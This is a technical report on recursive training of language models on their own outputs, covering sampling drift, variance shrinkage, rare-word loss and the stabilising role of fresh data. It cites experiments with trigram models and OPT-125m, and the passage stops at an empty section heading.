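# Training a model on targets it produces itself: how the targets degrade and what sampling noise contributes

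## What it means for a training target to depend on the model

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of text, and training adjusts its numerical weights to make some sequences more probable. Each training step pushes the model towards a target, which can be a distribution, a label or a number. In ordinary supervised training, the target comes from outside the model, usually from text or labels that people wrote. Many current methods instead compute the target from the model being trained, using its answers, votes, judgements or an average of its past weights. These self-referential targets need few or no human labels, but an error in one target can affect the model that produces the next.

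In each round of training, a model answers every question on a list sixteen times, and its developers train it on those answers. The trained model then answers the questions again to start the next round. Suppose that on one question the model gives answer A with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. Sixteen answers should contain about eleven As, but thirteen would not be unusual. If the developers fit the model exactly to a sample with thirteen As, it will then give A with probability 13/16, or about 0.81. The next sixteen answers are drawn with that new probability, and the original 0.7 is no longer stored anywhere in the loop.

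If a separate, frozen teacher at 0.7 supplies the sixteen answers each time instead, the first batch can contain thirteen As just as easily, but the second batch comes from 0.7 again, and the chance deviations average out over many batches. A fixed dataset gives the same protection. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls a training method "iterative" if its target depends on the current model and "noniterative" if it does not. Pre-training on a corpus is noniterative, and so is distillation, in which a student model learns to match a separate teacher. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, is iterative. This is true even when the reward comes from a fixed answer key, because the key only determines which answers count as correct, and many differently worded solutions can be correct. The model determines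 how probability divides among them, so the target can drift while the key stays the same.

In the thesis *Context Collapse* (Technical University of Munich, 2025), Ott writes the training loop as P(t) = Φ(P(t−1), ξ(t)), where P(t) is the model's distribution after round t, ξ(t) is the randomness in that round's sampling, and Φ combines sampling and refitting. The model after each round is therefore random, so two runs from the same starting model can produce different final models.

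### Six targets computed from the model

In the table, π(y) is the probability that the current model gives answer y to some fixed question.

| Target | Rule | What comes from outside, apart from the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Own samples | Draw m answers from π and fit their observed shares | Nothing |
| Own correct answers | π⁺(y) = c(y)·π(y)/ρ, where c(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the model's accuracy | The marking |
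| Majority vote | Label = the most frequent final answer among m; reward 1 for a match, 0 otherwise | Nothing |
| Own judgements | Reward = log π(y), or a score the model gives when prompted to act as judge | Nothing |
| Averaged past weights | φ ← αθ + (1−α)φ, where θ is the student's weights and φ the teacher's | Nothing from the average itself |
| Bootstrapped values | Push V(s) towards reward + γ·V(s′) | The reward |

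The row for correct answers covers STaR. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, the model writes out reasoning, is fine-tuned on the reasoning that reaches the correct answer, and then repeats the process. The vote needs no answer key, so *TTRL* (2025) could use it for reinforcement learning on unlabelled test questions. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), other methods use the same kind of vote to pick answers for plain fine-tuning.

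A model can judge its own answers in two ways. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, prompted Llama 2 70B to grade its own answers over three rounds of training, instead of using the usual separate, frozen reward model. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, study a simpler version in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it.

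*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses this averaging rule for its teacher. With α = 0.01, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the student at each step, so it takes about 69 steps to absorb half of a lasting change in the student.

Bootstrapped values are used in reinforcement learning, where V(s) estimates the total reward still to come from situation s. The target is the reward just received plus the discount factor γ times V(s′), the estimate for the next situation. If the estimate is 0.6 now and 0.8 one step later, with no reward in between and γ = 1, training pushes 0.6 up towards 0.8, whether or not 0.8 is right.

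### Entropy, divergence and sampling noise

The entropy of a distribution, H = −Σ p·log p, measures how widely it spreads its probability. In base-2 logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0.

The KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P·log(P/Q). If the target is the nine-in-ten coin and the model is still a fair coin, the divergence from target to model is 0.53 bits. The divergence from model to target is 0.74 bits, so the order matters. Huang and colleagues show that the standard training loss on a dataset equals the KL divergence from the data to the model plus the entropy of the data. A fixed dataset has a fixed entropy, so lowering the loss reduces the divergence by the same amount.

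A gradient is the direction in which to change the weights so that the objective improves fastest. Training usually estimates it from a handful of sampled answers, and this estimate is called a sampled gradient. Suppose the two-answer model has a single weight θ and the probability of A is 1/(1+e^(−θ)). When that probability is 0.7, each sampled A pushes θ up by 0.3 and each sampled B pushes it down by 0.7. The expected push is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, because the model already matches its target. But a sample of thirteen As and three Bs gives an average push of 0.11, so θ increases.

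Estimation variance measures the size of this chance error as the expected squared gap between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. If the model answers A with probability p, the share of As among m independent answers has variance p(1−p)/m. For p = 0.7 and m = 16, the variance is about 0.013 and the standard deviation about 0.11. Four times as many answers would halve the standard deviation.

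A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value equals its present value. One example starts with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. We flip it ten times, make a new coin whose probability of heads is the fraction of heads observed, and repeat with the new coin. The second coin's probability of heads may be 0.6 or 0.9, but its average over all possible outcomes is 0.7. Huang and colleagues prove that the weights of a model trained by plain gradient steps on its own unfiltered samples also form a martingale, and that the model's expected entropy can still fall.

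### Noise, systematic error and outside information

Sampling noise has no preferred direction. If it is the only cause of change over rounds, the result is neutral drift, in which some answers become more likely and others less likely purely by chance.

Systematic error points the same way on average, and no number of samples removes it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate it from sampling error in majority votes on questions with two possible answers. The sampling error is the chance that a vote over a finite sample picks a different answer from the one the model favours, and the systematic error is the possibility that the favoured answer is wrong. For a model that is right 40 per cent of the time, their bound on the sampling error with m answers is exp(−0.02m), which is 0.13 for 101 answers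 and under 0.0001 for 501. More samples therefore make the target worse, since a label taken from a single answer is right 40 per cent of the time and a majority label from 501 answers is almost never right. Wang and colleagues add that a wrong majority generally cannot be detected without outside supervision, because the pattern of votes is the same whether the model is confidently right or confidently wrong.

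Selection, meaning any step that reinforces some outputs more than others, also moves the target in a consistent direction. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the step favours. Keeping the correct answers raises accuracy, as intended. In Fu and colleagues' version of self-reward, the model maximises the log-probability reward minus a penalty for moving away from its current distribution. With equal weight on reward and penalty, the exact solution makes each answer's new probability proportional to the square of the old one, whether or not the answer is correct. A 0.6/0.4 split becomes 0.69/0.31 after one round, then 0.84/0.16, then 0.96/0.04. Entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0.23 in three rounds, without any sampling noise.

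Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor starting model on such loops shrinks exponentially over the rounds. But they define failure in a single round as the model giving its most probable answer a probability of one half or less, so a model that is confident in a wrong answer does not count as a failure. Filtering outputs by the model's own checks can still help. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that training on raw outputs can hurt performance, while strong self-verification of the same outputs brought gains in several domains. This works only if the model is, at least some of the time, better at checking answers than at producing them.

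Outside information is anything the training loop did not produce, such as fresh human data, an answer key or a frozen reference model. An outside source is called an anchor if it pulls the model back towards itself. *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) argues that an inflow of entropy from outside is necessary for long-term stability and almost sufficient. But stability does not guarantee accuracy, because varied but mistaken data would also supply entropy. An answer key adds knowledge of which answers are correct, though filtering with it can reduce variety.

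### A model with one number

A single number is enough to show how these influences add up. Let e(t) be the deviation from the desired target after t rounds, and let

e(t+1) = r·e(t) + b + noise.

The feedback factor r is the share of the current deviation that carries over to the next round. The systematic error is b. The noise has mean zero and standard deviation s, and is independent from round to round. At r = 0 no deviation carries over, as when each round fits a fixed target from scratch. At r = 1 all of it carries over, and above 1 the loop amplifies it.

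Start from e(0) = 0 and apply the rule t times. The noise from the latest round enters with weight 1, the noise from the round before with weight r, the one before that with r², and so on. Variances of independent terms add, and each weight enters squared:

variance after t rounds = s²·(1 + r² + r⁴ + … + r^(2(t−1))).

When r is below 1, the sum equals (1 − r^(2t))/(1 − r²), so the variance levels off at s²/(1 − r²). When r equals 1, every term is 1, so the variance is t·s² and the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of rounds. When r is above 1, the sum is (r^(2t) − 1)/(r² − 1), which grows exponentially.

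The systematic error adds up without squaring, to b·(1 + r + r² + … + r^(t−1)). This total levels off at b/(1 − r) when r is below 1 and equals b·t when r is 1. The table uses noise with s = 0.01 and, separately, a systematic error with b = 0.001.

| Feedback factor r | Standard deviation after 10 rounds (b = 0) | Standard deviation after 100 rounds (b = 0) | Mean deviation after 100 rounds (b = 0.001) |
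|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.05 | 0.040 | 4.1 | 2.6 |

The three loops are hard to tell apart after ten rounds, which is a reason to be cautious about short experiments. In the row for r = 1, a small bias grows as large as the noise after a hundred rounds, even though the noise starts out ten times larger. After that the bias is larger, because it grows in proportion to t and the noise only in proportion to √t.

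Each regime has some counterpart in the literature. Ott analyses linear regression repeatedly refitted to fresh samples of its own predictions, where the deviation carries over in full from each round to the next. With d coefficients, T data points per round and label noise of variance σ², the expected squared error after n rounds is nσ²d/(T − d − 1). For ten coefficients, 111 points per round and σ² = 1, this error grows by 0.1 every round.

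Fresh data brings r below 1. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies image generators that train each round on a share f of real data and a share 1 − f of their own output. For small errors, the contribution of a mistake made k rounds ago shrinks by a factor of (1 − f)^(2k), which matches r^(2k) in the derivation with r = 1 − f. After ten rounds, a mistake keeps 12 per cent of its effect if ten per cent of the data is real, and about a millionth if fifty per cent is. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a bound of the same form as b/(1 − r). The model stays within δ/(1 − κ) of a limiting distribution, where δ is the error per round and κ is the contraction factor. That limit can differ from the real data distribution, so a stable loop can still converge to the wrong distribution.

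The evidence for r above 1 is less direct. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the current student as its own teacher, small random fluctuations grew through the feedback until training diverged. This is consistent with r above 1, but nobody measured r.

The recursion is a guide to these cases, not a model of a neural network, which has billions of weights and in which training on one question changes the answers to others. Even with two answers, r need not be constant. In the self-rewarding example, a split of 0.51/0.49 becomes 0.52/0.48, so the deviation doubles each round near an even split and r is 2. Near certainty, a remaining probability of 0.01 drops to 0.0001, so r is almost 0. The noise also changes. Its variance, p(1−p)/m, vanishes when p reaches 0 or 1, so a simulated coin whose bias is refitted to ten heads out of ten will never land tails again. Similarly, a model refitted to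 its own samples can permanently lose a rare answer.

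## Refitting a model to a finite sample of its own output

In the simplest loop where a model trains on its own output, the model produces n answers, the next model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of those n, and the process repeats with a fresh sample from the new model. Nothing scores or filters the answers, and no outside data enters after the start, so any change over the rounds is neutral drift, the random change caused by sampling.

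### Two possible answers

Let p be the probability of answer A. The expected share of As in the sample is p, so p is a martingale, like the bias of the refitted coin.

But every run eventually ends at p = 0 or p = 1, because an answer that is missing from one sample never returns. From any p between 0 and 1, the chance that the next sample is all As or all Bs is p^n + (1−p)^n, which is never below 2/2^n. For n = 100 this lower bound is tiny, but it is the same in every round, so such a sample is certain to occur given enough rounds. Real runs get there much sooner than the bound suggests, because p first drifts close to 0 or 1.

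Because p is a martingale, its average over many runs stays at its starting value. Once every run has reached 0 or 1, that average equals the share of runs at 1. So if p starts at 0.2, 20% of runs end with A as the only answer and 80% end without it. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) plot 25 such runs with n = 100 in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, and each goes to 0 or 1.

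The final model repeats one answer forever, and that answer is a single random draw from the first model. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (Borkar, 2025) proves that this holds beyond coins, for almost any kind of sample, including vectors and whole functions of time, provided that each refit is exact. The loop converges to such a model if it receives no outside data, but not if an outside source keeps contributing samples, however few. The proof gives no convergence rates, and whether the result matters in practice depends on them.

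### How fast variety disappears

One measure of variety is the probability D that two independent answers from the model differ. D equals 1 minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities, so a 0.7/0.3 split between two answers gives D = 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42.

Now take two answers from the refitted model. Each is a copy of one of the n answers in the last sample. With probability 1/n they copy the same one, and then they must match. Otherwise they copy two separate draws from the old model, which differ with probability D. So the expected value of D after one round is

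(1 − 1/n)·D,

and after t rounds it is (1 − 1/n)^t times the starting value. Neither the number of possible answers nor their probabilities affect the factor. At n = 100 half the variety is gone after about 69 rounds, on average over runs. With sixteen answers per round, as in the example at the start of the report, it takes about 11.

Refitting also lowers entropy on average. The expected entropy after a refit equals the old entropy minus the expected KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the sample reproduces the old probabilities exactly. For the 0.7/0.3 model with sixteen answers, the first refit lowers the expected entropy by about 0.05 bits, from 0.88.

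Population geneticists have studied this process since the early 1930s under the name of the Wright–Fisher model. In that model a population holds a fixed number n of copies of a gene, and each copy in the next generation duplicates a randomly chosen copy from the last one. If i of the n copies carry some variant, the chance that j copies carry it a generation later is

(n choose j)·(i/n)^j·(1 − i/n)^(n−j),

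which is also the chance that a model with p = i/n produces j As among n answers. Crutchfield and Whalen (2018), in *Structural Drift*, use the same correspondence to describe chains of learners, each of which learns from samples that the previous one generated. For text, Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows that a model which stores only word frequencies, and whose corpus is replaced in full each round, follows the Wright–Fisher process exactly.

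The correspondence is useful because the geneticists Kimura and Ohta had already worked out the average number of rounds until only one answer remains, to a good approximation for large n. Runs that end with only A take −2n(1−p)·ln(1−p)/p rounds on average, and runs that lose A take −2np·ln(p)/(1−p). For n = 100 and a starting probability of 0.2, that is 179 rounds and 80 rounds. The average over all runs is 100 rounds, and in general it is 2n times the starting entropy in nats. A fair coin refitted to 100 flips therefore lasts about 139 rounds, and the 0.7/0.3 model refitted to sixteen answers lasts about 20.

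### Rare answers go first

The average loss of variety is a poor guide to which answers disappear. A word with probability p is missing from a sample of n words with probability (1−p)^n. If the word occurred once in the original data, p is 1/n, and it has about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round. Text contains many words that occur only once or twice, so the vocabulary can shrink quickly while D, which depends mostly on common words, barely changes.

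Suresh and colleagues calculate how likely a rare word is to survive later rounds. Each copy of the word leaves one copy in the next sample on average, and the actual number is close to a Poisson distribution, so a copy leaves none with probability about 1/e. Under this approximation, the descendants of one original copy survive for k rounds with probability 1 − e^(−g(k)), where g(1) = 1 and g(k) = 1 − e^(−g(k−1)). If the word started with λ copies, it is lost only when the descendants of all λ copies have died out. Its chance of surviving k rounds is at least 1 − e^(−λ·g(k)), and g(k) lies between 1/k and 3/k. For rare words this lower bound is nearly exact.

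| Occurrences in the original data | Survival after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

The number of rounds before a word disappears grows about linearly with its original count. A word that originally occurred n times has an even chance of surviving for a little under 3n rounds. Sample size affects survival only through that count, so a given word lasts about ten times as long if the corpus is ten times larger.

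Suresh and colleagues also tested the bounds on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They started from the WikiText-2 corpus and generated a million tokens per round. The bounds stayed tight for models with longer contexts, although the theory covers only models of single-word frequencies. The researchers found their results fairly reassuring, since common words and phrases would take a very large number of rounds to vanish. That is true of common words, but the results are less reassuring about rare ones, though few real pipelines would run for a hundred rounds anyway.

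### The bell curve

Models of images or other continuous data have no list of answers to count, so the usual simplified model of them is a normal distribution. Each round draws n numbers from the current distribution, computes their mean and variance, and uses these as the mean and variance of the next distribution. The variance measures how varied the model's output is, so collapse here means the variance goes to zero.

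The standard unbiased estimate of the variance divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1. With this estimate, the expected variance stays the same in every round of refitting, but Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance itself still goes to zero with probability one as the rounds continue.

The variance can stay constant on average yet shrink in a typical run because each round multiplies it by a random factor. The factor averages 1, and at a sample size of n = 100 its standard deviation is about 0.14. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% leaves 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98 of the original variance, so equal percentage rises and falls do not cancel. Each round adds the logarithm of the factor to the logarithm of the variance, and this change averages about −1/(n−1), or −0.0101 at n = 100. After 100 rounds the logarithm of the variance has fallen by about 1.01 on average, so a typical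 run keeps e^(−1.01), or 36%, of its original variance.

Individual runs vary a lot around that figure. After 100 rounds, about two thirds of them have between 9% and 150% of the original variance. The expected variance stays at 100% of the original because the variance grows very large in a few runs. With more rounds, these runs become rarer and their variances more extreme.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) simulated a version of this loop with a known mean, using 100 samples per round and 10,000 runs. The variance started at 1 and was 0.05 or less in about 10% of runs after 100 rounds and in more than 70% after 500. By round 500, however, the largest variance in any run was above 10,000, and the mean squared error was above 12,000. Most of that error came from a single run, because one run with a variance of 10,000 adds about 10,000 to the mean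 squared error over 10,000 runs. Xu and colleagues conclude that collapse is better defined by what happens to most runs than by expected error, because a developer trains a large model once and gets one outcome. This seems right, and it also means that papers may report either diverging error or vanishing variance for the same loop.

### Bias is a separate cause of shrinkage

Maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit a distribution, divides by n instead of n − 1 when estimating variance, so its estimate is on average 1 − 1/n times the true value. Over 100 rounds at n = 100, this bias reduces the expected variance to 37% of the original. That is close to the 36% above, but the two effects are separate and they multiply, so a typical run with maximum likelihood keeps about 13% of its variance after 100 rounds. Dividing by n − 1 removes the bias and brings the typical run back up to 36%,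 but no rescaling of this kind removes the sampling noise that causes the remaining loss. A larger correction could hold the typical run's variance steady, but it would make the expected variance grow without limit.

The rate proved by Suresh and colleagues covers both estimators. Their argument uses the standard deviation. It is the square root of the variance, and the average of a square root falls when the quantity under it fluctuates, even if that quantity's own average stays put. At sample size n the expected standard deviation falls by a fraction of about 1/(4n) per round. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, then gives

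P(standard deviation after k rounds > ε) ≤ (σ₀/ε)·exp(−k/(4n−1)),

where σ₀ is the starting standard deviation. For n = 100, the bound guarantees that 95% of runs have lost nine tenths of their standard deviation after about 2,100 rounds. The calculation with logarithms puts the true figure for the unbiased estimate nearer 1,300, so the bound is safe but loose. The time to collapse grows linearly with n in both cases.

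The mean also moves, taking a random step with variance σ²/n in each round, where σ² is the current variance. As σ² shrinks, the steps get shorter and the mean converges to a random point. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) shows that the moving mean and the shrinking variance contribute equally to the total loss of information, after disagreement over which contributes more. The model therefore loses information twice as fast when it has to estimate its variance as when the variance is known.

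In a single round with a sample of size n, errors in the mean and the variance each add about 1/(2n) to the expected KL divergence from the refitted normal distribution to the old one. More generally, each freely estimated parameter adds about 1/(2n), so the split between means and variances is equal in one dimension or in several independent ones. A normal distribution in d dimensions with a full covariance matrix has d means but d(d+1)/2 variances and covariances. For d = 10, that is 10 means and 55 variances and covariances. The error in the variance is arguably more dangerous, because the outputs of a narrowing model all still look plausible.

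### Larger samples in later rounds

All of these rates assume the same sample size n in every round. Xu and colleagues ask how fast n would have to grow to keep the total error bounded. They treat the changes in the model's parameter as a random walk, where n determines the length of each step and any bias in the estimator gives the steps a consistent direction.

If a model estimates only the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, its first fit, to n real samples, has an expected squared error of 1/n. Refitting it in round t to c(t)·n samples from the current model adds 1/(c(t)·n). The total error stays bounded exactly when the sum of 1/c(t) over all rounds is finite. The error therefore grows without bound if the sample size is constant, or even if it grows linearly, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit. It stays bounded if the sample size grows as t^(1+s) for any s above zero.

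| Growth of the sample, c(t) | Squared error after 1,000 fits, as a multiple of 1/n | Limit | Size of the last sample, as a multiple of n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | infinite | 1 |
| t | 8.5 | infinite | 999 |
| t^1.1 | 6.6 | 11.6 | about 2,000 |
| t² | 2.6 | 2.6 | about a million |
| 2^t | 2 | 2 | about 5 × 10^300 |

The line between bounded and unbounded error falls between the second and third rows, but those rows are nearly the same for any number of rounds that someone might actually run. The large difference between a constant sample size and one that grows at all matters more in practice, but linear growth over 1,000 rounds needs about 500 times as many samples in total as a constant n.

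The same condition keeps a model with discrete answers from losing all its variety. The expected D is its starting value times the product of the factors 1 − 1/n(t), where n(t) is the sample size in round t. This product stays above zero exactly when the sum of 1/n(t) is finite. If the sample starts at 100 and doubles every round, the expected loss of variety is about 2% in total.

Bias can make the requirement stricter, since it builds up faster than noise. Suppose the bias in one round is proportional to 1/n^ρ. If ρ is 1 or more, Xu and colleagues prove that growing the sample size as t^(1+s) is still enough for any s above zero. This covers many maximum-likelihood estimates, such as the estimate of an exponential distribution's rate, which has a bias of about 1/n of the rate. If ρ is below 1, the exponent of t has to exceed 1/ρ. A bias of 1/√n, for example, has ρ = 1/2, so the sample size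 has to grow faster than t². If the bias does not shrink with n, no schedule of sample sizes is enough.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues compare two estimators of a mean that have the same squared error per round, so measuring that error in a single round would not distinguish them. The first averages 100 samples and has no bias. The second averages 200 samples and then adds 1/√200. After 100 rounds, the first has a root-mean-square error of about 1 in each coordinate, while the second has moved about 7 in one direction.

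A random walk can also move the estimate towards the truth by chance. Xu and colleagues calculate the probability that a model refitted to its own samples is closer to the true parameter than the model fitted to real data. This probability does not depend on n and is below one half under every schedule. For a single mean, with the same number of samples each round, it is 35% after one refit, 19% after nine and 6% after ninety-nine. So a single published example of a model improving after one round of training on its own unfiltered samples is weak evidence that the method works.

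### Whether a better estimator could escape

A better estimate of the variance removes part of the shrinkage, but *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that no estimator can fundamentally outperform the rate above, and that collapse is unavoidable without intervention from outside the loop. The paper treats each round as a step of lossy compression, in which n samples carry all the information the next model gets about the last one.

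A theorem of this kind has to restrict what counts as an estimator, or as outperforming, because a crude method beats the rate when there are two answers. The method rounds each new estimate of p to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With 1,000 samples per round, a model at 0.7 then has less than a one in a hundred million chance of moving to another value in any round. Without rounding, it loses one of its answers after about 1,200 rounds on average. Rounding introduces a single error of up to 0.1 at the start and removes every distinction finer than the grid. This makes it unsuitable for language, where most of the answers the loop destroys have probabilities far below any usable grid step. Still, the example shows that "unavoidable" is a claim about estimators that try to follow the model's probabilities closely.

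Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), in *Model non-collapse*, prove a lower bound that holds for every estimator, but in a different loop. Each of the n samples in a round is real with probability α and otherwise comes from the previous estimate, with no label to show which. For fixed α and n, the worst-case expected squared error over all possible true distributions is, in every round, at least a constant divided by nα. The constant depends on the number of possible answers. Running the loop for longer therefore cannot push the error towards zero if each round discards the earlier samples. The bound's conditions fail at α = 0, so it does not apply to the purely synthetic loop.

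### Partial refits and partial replacement

In real training, a step usually moves the model only part of the way towards the latest sample instead of refitting it exactly. Suppose the new probability of each answer is 1 − η parts the old probability and η parts its share of the sample. The noise is then multiplied by η and its variance by η², so D is multiplied by 1 − η²/n each round. With sixteen answers and η = 0.1, half the variety is gone after about 1,100 rounds, compared with 11 for an exact refit. The drift is a hundred times slower per round but ends in the same place, as long as nothing else acts on the model. Small steps are probably the main reason the rates for exact refitting overstate the danger for ordinary training runs.

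Replacing only part of a corpus works similarly. In Riis's model, each round replaces a fraction α of the text with newly generated text. For a corpus of C words, each round adds variance proportional to α/C. Replacing half of the corpus therefore halves the rate of drift compared with replacing all of it, and replacing a tenth cuts the rate to a tenth, so the drift per generated word stays the same.

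The right value of n is easy to overestimate. A developer who collects sixteen answers to each of 10,000 questions has 160,000 samples, but if the questions are unrelated, each distribution of answers drifts as it would with n = 16. A network that applies what it learns from one question to others pools some of these samples, so its effective n is between 16 and 160,000 and cannot be calculated from the theory.

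Drift also depends on the model's structure, because it affects only the points where more than one next symbol is possible. Crutchfield and Whalen study learners that infer small probabilistic machines from strings of symbols. If a machine strictly alternates between 0 and 1, the next learner recovers it exactly from any sufficiently long string, so the machine never changes. This suggests that in a language model, near-certain regularities such as spelling would outlast variety in wording or in approaches to a problem.

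An exact refit gives zero probability to everything missing from the sample, whereas a neural network always leaves some probability on unseen text. An answer that drops out of one sample can therefore return in a later one, but the model may also produce different text in its place. Riis ran ten rounds of refitting on a model of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction that predicts each word from the two before it, or from a shorter context when it has never seen that pair. The rare two-word contexts disappeared, so the model used shorter contexts more often, and its text remained fluent but became more generic.

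## Do trained models lose variety as fast as sampling noise predicts?

The drift formulas describe a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its latest sample. A trained network only approximates them, so it may lose variety faster or slower than the formulas predict. A researcher can test this by calculating how much variety a corpus would lose from sampling noise alone, using only the original frequencies and the sample size, and comparing the result with a real run. If the network loses more, it is adding errors of its own, and if it loses less, something is restoring lost material. The prediction should have no free parameter, because a curve with an adjustable rate can fit almost any steady decline.

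*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments, which did not compare the loss of variety with what sampling noise predicts. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text and then, round after round, on text generated by its predecessors. Its perplexity on real Wikipedia text started at 34, which is equivalent to choosing the next token from 34 equally likely ones. It rose by 20 to 28 points, but only slightly when each round included a tenth of the original data. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so the results are better evidence about the effect of favouring likely text than about sampling noise.

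### Word counts in two books

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, made this comparison with trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. Le trained the first model on 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*, and each later model on 30,000 tokens that included samples from its predecessor. Le ran this for twelve rounds with five random seeds and tracked rare-word coverage, which is the number of words outside the book's 1,000 most common that still appear in the training text, as a share of the number in the first round. To get the sampling-noise prediction, Le replaced the model with a table of word counts and drew the synthetic tokens from it at random, ignoring context.

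| Fresh text in each round | Coverage, Darwin | Coverage, Melville | Coverage from the fresh part alone, Darwin | Growth in perplexity, Darwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.18 | – | 7.7 times |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 1.3 times |

The predicted coverage after twelve rounds equals the measured coverage to two decimals in all eight cases, and the largest error in any round is 0.028. The approximation for rare words is consistent with this result. A word that occurs once in the first corpus has about a 14% chance of lasting twelve rounds, and a word that occurs twice has about a 25% chance, so a coverage of 0.20 is expected if most rare words started with one or two copies.

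The match is partly expected, because a trigram model is itself a table of counts, and text sampled from it keeps the word frequencies almost by design. Still, the result shows that the differences between this model and independent draws, such as words occurring in phrases, hardly affect how many rare words survive. Those differences do matter a great deal for whether the text makes sense. By round twelve the Darwin model was producing text like "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept", because the combinations of words that make a sentence coherent are much rarer than the words themselves.

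Fresh text preserves more coverage of rare words than its share of the corpus suggests. With 10% fresh text, the fresh part alone covers only 0.15 of the rare words, but the whole corpus covers 0.49. Words from earlier fresh batches survive for a few rounds before drift removes them, so the corpus contains some words from several batches at once. Le also tried keeping every past corpus. Coverage then necessarily stays at 1.00 because the original text is never removed, and perplexity on Darwin grows by a factor of 1.3 instead of 7.7.

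An earlier version of Le's study shows how a free parameter can hide errors. It fitted a formula with one rate of loss to the runs without fresh text. The formula predicted the final coverage in the other runs to within about 0.03, but it was off by up to 0.17 in earlier rounds. It assumed that 10% fresh text supplies 10% of the rare words, which is too low at the start, and it also misjudged how much copying preserves. The two errors cancelled at the end. The count-based prediction has no free parameter that could hide errors in this way. It also held when Le let the source text change from round to round, with an error of at most 0.009 across fifteen combinations of the speed of change and the share of fresh text.

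### Neural networks

Riis's theory also rests on word counts, and Riis does not claim that transformers follow the same dynamics. Le's results show that they need not. Le first trained a very small transformer that writes one character at a time, starting from scratch in each round, on 60,000 characters of Darwin. After six rounds without fresh text, coverage had fallen to 0.04, compared with 0.41 when 30% of the text was fresh. Most of the loss came in the first round, because a model that writes letter by letter misspells most rare words. These copying errors add to any loss from sampling.

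OPT-125m departed from the drift prediction in the other direction. Le fine-tuned it on 4,000 blocks of 64 tokens per round, restarting each round from the original pretrained weights. Unlike Shumailov and colleagues, Le sampled from the model's own probabilities without a human-written prompt, which makes the runs a much cleaner test of sampling noise. The first copy kept 0.75 of the model's rare words, slightly less than the 0.78 that drift predicts. But after ten rounds the model still had 0.59, compared with a prediction of 0.33. With 30% and 50% fresh text, coverage settled at 0.81 and 0.89, within 0.01 and 0.04 of the drift predictions.

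Keeping more words did not keep the model accurate. In the run without fresh text, perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102.

Le attributes the extra coverage to the pretrained weights, which were trained on far more text than any round's corpus and still give some probability to words that the corpus has lost. Because every round starts again from these weights, the lost words can return.

To test this, Le compared models that restart from the pretrained weights each round with models that inherit the previous round's weights. Both trained on abstracts of computational linguistics papers from 2023 to 2026, written after OPT's pretraining, with 30% fresh text. Le then measured how much probability the models gave to rare words in held-out human abstracts, relative to a baseline model trained only on fresh text. In late rounds, the restarted models gave a rare word about 62% of the baseline's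 probability (geometric mean), and this share had levelled off. The inheriting models gave it about 44%, and their share was still falling by about 7% per round.

This supports the explanation, but does not measure how large the reserve is in the OPT run without fresh text, where the big gap from drift appeared. Drift had already predicted the coverage well with 30% fresh text. The second experiment also measures probabilities instead of counting words in the training corpus.

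Le also tested facts that the pretrained weights do not contain, by inventing 2,000 people, assigning each to a city, and training OPT on sentences about where they live. With 30% fresh text, restarted models named the right city for 19% of the people and inheriting models for 65%. The inheriting models even beat a model trained only on fresh text, which scored 55%, because they kept adding to what they had learned before. So inherited weights were worse for ordinary rare words but much better for new facts. They also preserved outdated facts. When 40% of the people moved between rounds, inheriting models named a former city for 21% of people and restarted models for 8%. This error is systematic, since a larger sample would only reproduce the former city more accurately.

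### Smoothing and sharpening

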